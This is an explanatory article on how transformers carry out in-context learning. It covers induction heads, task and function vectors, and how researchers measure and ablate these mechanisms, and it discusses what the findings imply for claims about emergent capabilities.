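# Mechanistic explanations of in-context learning and what they imply about the limits of emergent capabilities

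## What are in-context learning and emergent capabilities?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or patterns in its prompt (the text it receives as input) without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). For example, a prompt might read "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 6 =". Both completed sums are one too high, so the answer that fits the pattern is 15. A model that answers 15 has used the prompt, while one that answers 14 has used ordinary addition, which it stored in its weights during training. Storing information this way is called in-weights learning.

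Most prompts mix the two. In "sea -> mer; dog -> chien; bread ->", the examples show that the task is translation into French, but the word "pain" has to come from the weights.

The term in-context learning became common with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave GPT-3 several worked examples, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"), one example, or only an instruction, and never updated its weights. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a new word in a sentence after seeing one definition. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or just recognises one from its training. Most arguments about what in-context learning can and cannot do still depend on the answer.

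Measuring the two kinds of learning separately requires control over what the model saw in training. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) did this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using small models and pictures of handwritten characters. Each input held eight labeled pictures, then a ninth for the model to label. For the in-context test, they used two characters that were not in the training data, with four examples of each, and randomly reassigned the labels 0 and 1 every time. The model could not have learned in training which label went with which character, so it had to use the examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the in-weights test, the ninth picture showed a character from training that was not among the eight examples, so the model had to recall its label from training. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600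 tries.

### How a transformer processes a prompt

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts off the residual stream: one running vector per position in the text, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

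h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and Attn is the sum of the layer's attention heads. Each head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and compares it with a "key" from that position and each earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one, then writes a weighted mix of information from those positions into the current one. MLP is the feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately and where a good deal of factual recall seems to happen.

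Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, so "1 + 3 = 5" can affect what the model computes after the last equals sign only through attention heads. This is why so much work on in-context learning is about them.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training runs the model over huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A model with only this training is a base model. Chat assistants and models trained to reason go through further stages, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

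Nothing in next-token training mentions tasks or worked examples. Whatever ability a base model has to use them is a by-product of predicting text.

### Two measurements under one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two quantities. The first is accuracy on few-shot tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes a model's answer as Â = F_θ(D, Q), where F is the model, θ its fixed weights, D the demonstrations and Q the query. Accuracy is how well Â matches the correct answer, averaged over many demonstrations and queries.

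The second has no tasks in it at all. Text usually gets easier to predict as a document goes on, because there is more to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, and called the result the in-context learning score. They admitted that the two positions were somewhat arbitrary. By token 50 the language and type of document are clear, token 500 was near the end of their 512-token window, and other choices gave the same conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, proposed the less confusing name token-loss difference and flipped the sign, so that a higher number means more improvement:

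token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The second measure has merit because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks and it covers everything a model gets out of context. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that any data in which context non-trivially improves later predictions will produce some kind of in-context learning. On this view, few-shot tasks are a small part of in-context learning, which also includes following instructions, continuing a time series, and working out what "it" refers to in a sentence.

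But the token-loss difference mostly measures repetition. Names and stock phrases recur, and a model can predict the second half of a recurring phrase by copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in the text they used to train one-billion-parameter models completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same window. An ordinary model's token-loss difference rises sharply early in training. When they recomputed it using only positions where copying gives the wrong answer, there was no sudden rise.

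In many few-shot tasks, called abstractive tasks, the model cannot copy the answer from the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it has to produce "Cairo". A model could become very good at copying, and so raise its token-loss difference a lot, without getting any better at abstractive tasks.

Subtraction can also mislead, because a model can show a big improvement between token 50 and token 500 if it started out badly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard model with a "looped" one that runs the same block of layers twice. The looped model improved more from early to late positions, yet its predictions were worse than the standard model's at the end of the text.

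Switching off parts of models gives the most direct evidence that the measures differ. Yin and Steinhardt disabled sets of attention heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling one set badly hurt few-shot accuracy but had little effect on the token-loss difference. Disabling another set, the heads that copy repeated sequences, had the opposite pattern in all but the smaller models. The gap between the two sets' effects on the token-loss difference narrowed as models grew. So a claim that a mechanism "explains in-context learning" means little unless we know which quantity the researchers measured.

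Some few-shot accuracy also comes from copying rather than working out the task. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model averaged 20.6% accuracy over 34 abstractive tasks, but only 15.1% when they excluded examples that shared the answer.

### What "emergent" means

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of published results, gives the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Typically, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. On a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models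 until they reached 68 billion.

As those two figures suggest, the threshold depends on more than the task. Wei and colleagues say that better training data could lower it. They also describe a judgment that proved premature. When given one example, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change to the architecture, later passed the test.

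The word has since come to cover at least three claims, and an ability can satisfy one of them without the others.

Calling an ability emergent means, in part, that small models lack it, which can only be known by comparing models of different sizes. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, point out that small models can sometimes perform a supposedly emergent task if they get enough help.

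Another is that the ability arrives suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets Wei and colleagues' definition as requiring this, so an ability that develops smoothly does not count. Suddenness is hard to establish. Rogers and Luccioni note that developers tend to release models at a few widely spaced sizes, which makes gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Researchers also disagree about whether the jumps are artefacts of how they score the tests.

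The remaining claim, that nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability, matters most for the question of limits but is also the most ambiguous. Rogers and Luccioni note that it could mean either that the training data held nothing relevant or that the developers did not know it did. ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves may have surprised people, but the web is full of chess transcripts. Rogers and Luccioni found no evidence of any ability that was emergent in the first, stronger sense. Such evidence would require a way to trace a given output to the training text that supports it, and they knew of no adequate method.

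Many of Wei and colleagues' examples are few-shot tests, which a model can pass only if it can use a prompt. This is one reason some researchers hold that emergent abilities are simply in-context learning.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that a jump in benchmark scores does not show emergence. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new and often smaller description is enough to predict its behaviour. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, propose testing for this by checking whether a compact internal mechanism tracks the ability and whether interfering with that mechanism changes the ability. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested this way.

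### What a mechanistic explanation has to show

A language model's developers have all its weights, so they already have a complete mathematical description of it. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that such a description would be useless for explaining any particular behaviour. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts involved, how they affect one another, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. In a transformer, the mechanism identified is usually a circuit, which is a small set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them.

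A head that is active when the model does the task might not contribute to it, so researchers have to intervene to find out. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component and see what the model can no longer do. The crude version replaces the component's output with zeros, which may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Yin and Steinhardt used the less disruptive mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average over many prompts.

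Activation patching is more precise. The researcher copies an internal activation, meaning the numbers that a component produces while processing a text, from one run of the model into another. With the opening example it would go like this:

1. Run the model on "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 6 =" and save its activations. Suppose that it answers 15.
2. Run it on the same prompt with correct sums, "1 + 3 = 4; 7 + 12 = 19; 8 + 6 =". It should answer 14.
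3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the first run.
4. See whether the answer moves from 14 towards 15, then repeat with other components.

If the answer does change, that activation was sufficient, in this setting, to carry the instruction to add one more. Patching in the other direction, from the correct sums into the altered ones, tests whether the activation is necessary. The two tests can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Restoring a single head has no effect if the behaviour needs two heads together, and removing one has no effect if the other is enough by itself. Some models also have backup heads that become active when the main one fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the main head looked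 much less important than it was.

Patching also reveals only the parts of the computation that differ between the two prompts. In the example, the components that do ordinary addition would be active in both runs, so patching would not reveal them. A result also can't be assumed to hold for prompts unlike the ones in the experiment. Researchers often patch one place at a time, which can miss effects that depend on several places at once. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out exactly which interactions go undetected in some idealised cases.

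Both methods explain function, meaning which mechanisms produce a finished model's behavior. Explaining origin, or why the model developed those mechanisms, requires experiments that change the training. Chan and colleagues varied the training data. Şahin and colleagues stopped rewarding their model for predicting tokens that it could have copied, and found that it could still do abstractive tasks.

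Whether a finished model relies on copying heads and whether it needed them during training are separate questions. Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many of the heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy began as copying heads earlier in training. Ablating the copying heads that remain in a finished model cannot show whether that earlier stage was needed.

Function and origin also suggest different kinds of limit. If in-context learning only picks out tasks that the model stored during training, the training data set the limit, and a prompt can only call up skills the model already has. If the model can instead work out a rule that was not in its training data, the limit depends on what its layers can compute from a prompt. For example, Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem requiring a certain number of sequential steps might need a model with at least about that many layers.

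The central question is whether we can tell which abilities a model can or cannot acquire from knowing how in-context learning works and what data produced it. Much of the cleanest evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial data, but the disputed abilities are those of large language models, many of which have had substantial training beyond next-token prediction.

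## How does a model copy a pattern from its context?

The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains [A][B] and later reaches [A] again, the head makes [B] more likely. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data, so the model is using the prompt rather than its weights, though in a very simple way.

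### The circuit, step by step

Take a story about someone with the invented name Vela Quist, which a model could not have stored during training, and suppose that each word is one token:

Vela Quist smiled and Vela

The next word should be "Quist". An induction head can't produce it alone, because it depends on another head in an earlier layer. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, construct a minimal version of the circuit. The residual stream at each position has room for three things: the token there, the token before it, and a prediction. The circuit then works like this:

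1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity across. Position 2 now holds "Quist, preceded by Vela", and position 3 holds "smiled, preceded by Quist".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 computes a query from the current token, "Vela". It compares the query with a key from each position, which it computes from the "preceded by" part. Only position 2 matches.
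3. The head reads the token at position 2, "Quist", and writes it into the prediction part of position 5. This raises the logit of "Quist".

Matching and copying use separate weights. Let h_j be the residual stream at position j as it enters the second layer, and let i be the current position. The matching operation, or query-key circuit, is:

s_ij = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j)

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

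W_Q extracts the current token from h_i, and W_K extracts the preceding token from h_j. Their dot product s_ij is large when the two agree. The second line turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The copying operation, or output-value circuit, is:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V h_j

Here W_V and W_O turn the token stored at position j into a vector that raises that token's logit. If position 2 matches and scores 5, and the other four positions score 0, then position 2 gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of the attention.

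The head attends to position 2 because of what came before it, then copies whatever is there. The matching doesn't use the word "Quist" itself, so the rule works for any B.

Models can also produce the same behaviour in another way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a circuit in which the earlier head attends to previous occurrences of the current token and copies their position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

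### Why two layers are normally needed

When "Quist" enters the first layer, its vector contains only the word and perhaps its position, not the fact that "Vela" came before it. A first-layer head therefore can't use that fact to select position 2. One layer has to add the information to the vector before a head in a later layer can use it.

A very large one-layer model could get around this. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that the number of heads in a one-layer transformer, multiplied by the vector length and the number of bits of precision, has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. In a two-layer transformer, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

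The proof uses sequences like "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The tokens before the last one form pairs of a marker and a bit, and one of the markers is a question mark. The correct final output is the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which here is 0. In a one-layer model, the attention score of each bit can't depend on the marker next to it, so the bits contribute the same summary to the head's output wherever the earlier question mark is. To get the answer right for every position of that question mark, the summary has to preserve all the bits, and longer sequences have more bits.

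### Averaging over several matches

Most tokens, unlike an invented surname, have several likely continuations. If a head gives equal attention to every match, its output is an average of what followed each match. Edelman and colleagues call such a head a statistical induction head.

They studied it with Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain with its own probabilities, so a model could not store the probabilities in its weights and had to estimate them from the sequence so far. Consider this sequence of three symbols:

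a b a c a b b a b c a

The current symbol is a. The four earlier a's were followed by b, c, b and b, in that order. A head that copied only the most recent match would predict b with certainty. Averaging over all four matches gives 75% for b, 25% for c and 0% for a. These are the in-context bigram frequencies, where a bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens.

Four observations are not much evidence, so the best prediction is a little less confident. If all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, it is:

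P(next = j | current = i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Here c_ij is the number of times j has followed i, N_i is the number of times anything has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. In the example, b gets (3 + 1) / (4 + 3), or 57%, c gets 29% and a gets 14%.

Edelman and colleagues found that small two-layer transformers came close to this optimum. Early in training, the models gave every symbol the same probability. They then used how often each symbol had appeared, which in the example would favour a even though a has never followed itself, before switching rapidly to bigram frequencies. By the end, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, and heads in the second attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, as in the construction.

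*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) tested whether models rely on this circuit by replacing the signal along each connection between components, one at a time, with its average value. In two-layer transformers trained on enough different chains, the important connections formed the expected circuit, which records the previous symbol, finds matches, and averages over what followed them. But the queries, keys and values ran mostly through the first feed-forward layer, which an induction head doesn't need.

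Heads can also match on more than one token. The example ends in "c a", which occurred once before, followed by b. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough to match on the last k tokens, for any k. The best earlier construction with one head per layer needed three layers. The two-layer result shows that suitable weights exist, but the paper's proof that training finds them covers only k = 1, in a simplified transformer.

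### The prefix-matching score

Tracing the weights is much harder in a large model, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head has to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They used random tokens because in ordinary text a head might attend to a word only for being a plausible continuation.

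The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the right place. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show the model a random sequence of L tokens twice and compute:

score = (1/L) × the sum of a(i, i − L + 1) for i from L + 1 to 2L

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. For L = 3, the input might be "K R T K R T":

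- At position 4, the current token is K, and the right place is position 2, the R that followed the first K.
- At position 5, the current token is R, and the right place is position 3.
- At position 6, the current token is T, and the right place is position 4, the K that followed the first T.

If a head gives these places 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions would score (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 3, or about 0.21. With the 50-token sequences that Aoyama and colleagues normally use, an even spread would score about 0.014, so an induction head is easy to spot.

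A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not that it affects the answer. One head in a large model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. Using random tokens to score heads seems to make little difference, even though they are unlike a normal prompt. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, scored the heads of a seven-billion-parameter model on both random sequences and real prompts, and found similar distributions.

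### The 2022 case for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant the token-loss difference, not accuracy on few-shot tasks. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and presented six lines of evidence. They rated each one by how well it supports the claim that induction heads do most of the work:

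| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | No rating | Plausibility only |
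| The weights of small models reveal how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | No rating |
| Small and large models behave alike | No rating | Analogy only |

The only strong evidence for the claim comes from attention-only models, which have no feed-forward layers and are much simpler than any language model in practical use.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the difference in loss between token 50 and token 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, on geometric average.

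The loss curve also had a visible bump at that point. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but here it fell faster for a while, which happened nowhere else. The curve averages over everything the model predicts, so most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would change it far too little to be visible. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

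Changes in individual predictions are also consistent with copying by induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" because it had followed "Mrs" both times before.

But two things can appear together because they have a common cause. Perhaps models learn to combine heads from different layers in this window, and induction heads are only one result. The timing is also less precise for the large models, because the researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots from training, compared with 200 for the small ones.

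To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The model learns α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key for "Quist" can now contain "Vela" without help from another head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. So the ability to match on the previous token seems to be what one-layer models were missing. The experiment doesn't rule out that large models later develop other mechanisms.

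Ablations gave more direct evidence. When the researchers removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models, they found that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They kept the later heads' attention patterns fixed, so the test measured what each head copied but not how it affected where later heads attended. Previous-token heads would therefore look unimportant, because their only role is to affect where induction heads attend. In small models with feed-forward layers, the researchers considered the evidence only suggestive, because attention heads and feed-forward layers could produce in-context learning jointly.

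*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later trained small transformers on an in-context learning task, then removed the direct effect of first-layer heads on the output while leaving the induction circuits intact. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training, the first layer affected accuracy almost entirely through what it supplied to the second.

The simple rule describes most, but not all, of what a real induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported a test of this in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. The previous-token head kept 99% of its contribution. For the induction head, exact matching on one token preserved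 about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens raised this to about 75%, which leaves roughly a quarter unexplained even in a tiny model.

The argument for applying the small-model findings to large models is that models of all sizes had the same bump, formed induction heads and ended up with about the same token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues pointed out the main weakness of this argument, which is that large models have many more heads, so they have room for other combinations of heads that wouldn't fit in small models, and these could form at the same time as induction heads.

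### Approximate matching

Exact copying can't translate a sentence or classify a new example. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same circuit could do both if it worked with meanings rather than exact tokens. The pattern would be [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* is similar to A and B* is similar to B. The matching operation already allows for this because it is a dot product, which is high when two vectors point in similar directions. If earlier layers give the English and French words for "large" similar vectors, one can match the other.

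In classification, the match has to be approximate, but the label can be copied exactly. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a prompt with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number identifies one of four types of line, each pairing a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. Given "January kiwi:", a head can match the line "June grape: 1", since both combine a month with a fruit, and then copy the label "1". In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with the 25% or so expected if attention were spread evenly over four equally common types.

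Translation needs approximate copying as well. Another head in the same model, the one with a copying score of only 0.20, processed one sentence in English, French and German. It attended to the word in an earlier language whose translation should come next, and its attention moved back and forth where the word order differed. Its output did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and the researchers guessed that later layers complete the translation.

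Both heads also attended to the right places in repeated random sequences, so they were induction heads by the behavioural definition. This makes it plausible that one mechanism does both jobs. But the researchers hand-picked the heads and did not test whether the model could still translate or classify without them. They also could not trace how the heads worked, because they had no good method for models with feed-forward layers.

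The idea also doesn't fully explain how a model produces an answer that is not in the prompt. In "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", approximate matching can match Egypt to Greece or China, but copying then yields Athens or Beijing. "Cairo" is similar to those words because it is also a capital city, but some mechanism still has to combine "capital" with "Egypt" and retrieve the answer from the weights.

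### What later experiments found

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their large models. Later studies removed induction heads from models that people use and found that the heads matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to infer from context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other, randomly chosen heads had little effect.

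Pouw and colleagues ran a similar test on SpiritLM, a language model for text and speech. The prompt gave one or more written sentences with recordings, and the model had to speak a new sentence. Removing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech sharply reduced performance, even though the examples shared no words with the new sentence. Removing 50 random heads did much less damage. Both studies used the cruder form of ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, but they removed the random heads the same way.

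These results show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in larger models, but not that they account for most of it. There are two reasons to doubt that they do.

In the original data, the token-loss difference after the bump was about 0.4 nats in both tiny two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks, so this measure hardly reflects whatever makes them better.

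Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in all but the smaller models depends much more on a different set of heads, which carry information about the task.

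## How does a model work out which task the examples show?

To answer "Cairo" in the country-capital example, a model first has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals. In 2023, two research groups independently found that language models often represent a task like this as a single vector. Researchers can take the vector from one prompt and insert it into another that has no examples, and the model will then usually name the capital.

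### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples S into a task vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query x:

θ = A(S)

answer = f(x; θ)

A transformer doesn't have to work this way. Every layer can attend to both the examples and the query, so the model could keep comparing them right up to the last layer. To test the idea, Hendel and colleagues had to keep the query out of the first stage and the examples out of the second. For capitals, the procedure goes like this:

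1. Run the model on "Greece → Athens, China → Beijing, Peru →". Peru is a dummy query, there only to keep the real one out of the vector.
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow, after one of the middle layers. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Egypt →", with no examples, and overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector, after the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. They can still attend to "Egypt", but anything they use from the examples has to come through the vector.

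Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model named capitals correctly 17% of the time with neither examples nor the vector, 84% with the vector, and 86% with examples. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, the vector preserved about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Vectors from different examples of the same task were also close together, as expected if they represent the task rather than the particular examples.

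The researchers then tested vectors that conflicted with the examples. They gave a model examples that put verbs into the past tense, but inserted the vector for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time, even though it could still attend to the past-tense examples. When the examples showed the task of choosing the last item in a list and the inserted vector was for choosing the first, the model chose the first item 78% of the time.

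Researchers can sometimes read a task vector by treating it as if it were the model's final output and seeing which tokens score highest. For the task of naming capitals, the top-scoring tokens for LLaMA's vector included "Paris", "capital" and "cities", although the prompt never named the task. But the same method gave mostly single letters and words like "the" for Pythia 12B, so a vector can work without being readable in this way.

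### Function vectors

The other group, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. For antonyms, the method is:

1. Run the model on many prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" and record each head's average output at the last position. Call this ā.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", so that the examples no longer show a consistent task.
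3. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output with ā, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer, "late", goes up:

   effect = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head output = ā) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

4. Average each head's effect over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 heads out of 448.
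5. Add up those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector:

   v = Σ ā

They then added v to the residual stream at the end of a prompt with no examples. On six tasks, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries the model could answer correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector reproduces.

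These vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completes "When I think of the word "x", it usually means" with the opposite of x. With the antonym vector, it did so 67.7% of the time. Given "When you think of Netherlands,", it normally continues with tulips and windmills, but with the country-capital vector it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

The vector seems to do more than make certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. Todd and colleagues tested this by building substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words in the same proportions. The substitute partly worked for capitals, with 58.1% accuracy compared with 83.2% for the original, but for antonyms accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Adding the original vectors in late layers also had much less effect than adding them in earlier ones, which suggests that the layers in between process them.

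A function vector seems to be more like a reference to a procedure than the procedure itself. The vector specifies "capital of", and the model's weights supply "Cairo" for Egypt. This looks like task retrieval, in which the model uses the prompt to identify a task from training and then applies what it stored about that task. But the tasks tested were ones such as antonyms, plurals and capitals, which web text covers thoroughly. Success on them doesn't show whether a model could form a working vector for a rule that was not in its training data.

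The heads that researchers identify as carrying the vector also depend somewhat on the search method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on a task's prompts differs from their expected output on general text. For language tasks, this method and Todd and colleagues' method shared only 2 of 10 heads.

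### How the examples add up

A prompt usually has several examples, and the model has to turn them into one vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that it comes close to simply adding them. For each example, they blocked attention so that the last position could see only that example and the query, and extracted a separate vector v_i. They then looked for weights that would reproduce the vector from the full prompt:

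v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

In Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 is a perfect match). Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples also produced most of the real vector's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a similar conjecture about task vectors.

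A model gives some examples more weight than others. In a past-tense task, "cut → cut" also fits the rule "repeat the word", but "go → went" does not. Wang and colleagues built ten-example prompts in which only three examples were unambiguous. The function-vector heads gave those three 61% of the attention that went to examples. When the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information in earlier layers, the share was 32%, close to an even split. The model apparently compares the examples with one another before adding them up.

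An induction head selects positions by how well they match the current token, whereas the function-vector heads in these ambiguous prompts favoured examples that made the task clear. Both kinds of head then average over the positions they select.

### Where one vector falls short

The task vector works much less well than average on some tasks. Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy when given examples, 26% with only the task vector, and 10% with neither. Yet its vector for Spanish to English worked almost as well as the examples did, and LLaMA 13B's vectors worked well in both directions. Whether one vector is enough seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

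Tasks with two parts are also difficult for function vectors. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of words and asked for the plural of the last one. Accuracy was 90% with ten examples but only 28% with the function vector. The model must select a word and then transform it, and these two steps may rely on different mechanisms.

When a vector fails, it may be that the model was using more than one, or that the researchers didn't extract the right one. Todd and colleagues found a case that favours the second explanation. To get a vector for "capital of the last country in the list", they tried arithmetic on three simpler ones:

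v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

The vector built by this arithmetic scored 60%, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32% for the examples themselves. So a single vector could represent this task, although the usual extraction method had not produced it. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for the examples.

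*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not work in prompts without examples on Google's newer Gemma 3 models. In models where they did work, they were generally effective only when taken from the colon just before an answer. This suggests that the model forms a usable task vector when it needs one, instead of maintaining it throughout the prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* also cites evidence that combining activations from several layers and several arrows improves task vectors, which suggests that no single position in one layer holds all the information about the task.

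The good results come from some of the simplest few-shot tasks. Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers, and they thought harder problems, such as arithmetic reasoning, might need something more elaborate than one vector.

### Function-vector heads against induction heads

Induction heads and function vectors are rival explanations of few-shot learning, and Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models. They scored every attention head on prefix matching and on Todd and colleagues' shuffled-prompt test. They counted the top 2% on the first score as induction heads and the top 2% on the second as function-vector heads.

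In seven of the models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing many induction heads would therefore also remove some heads that help to carry the task, which would make induction look more important than it is.

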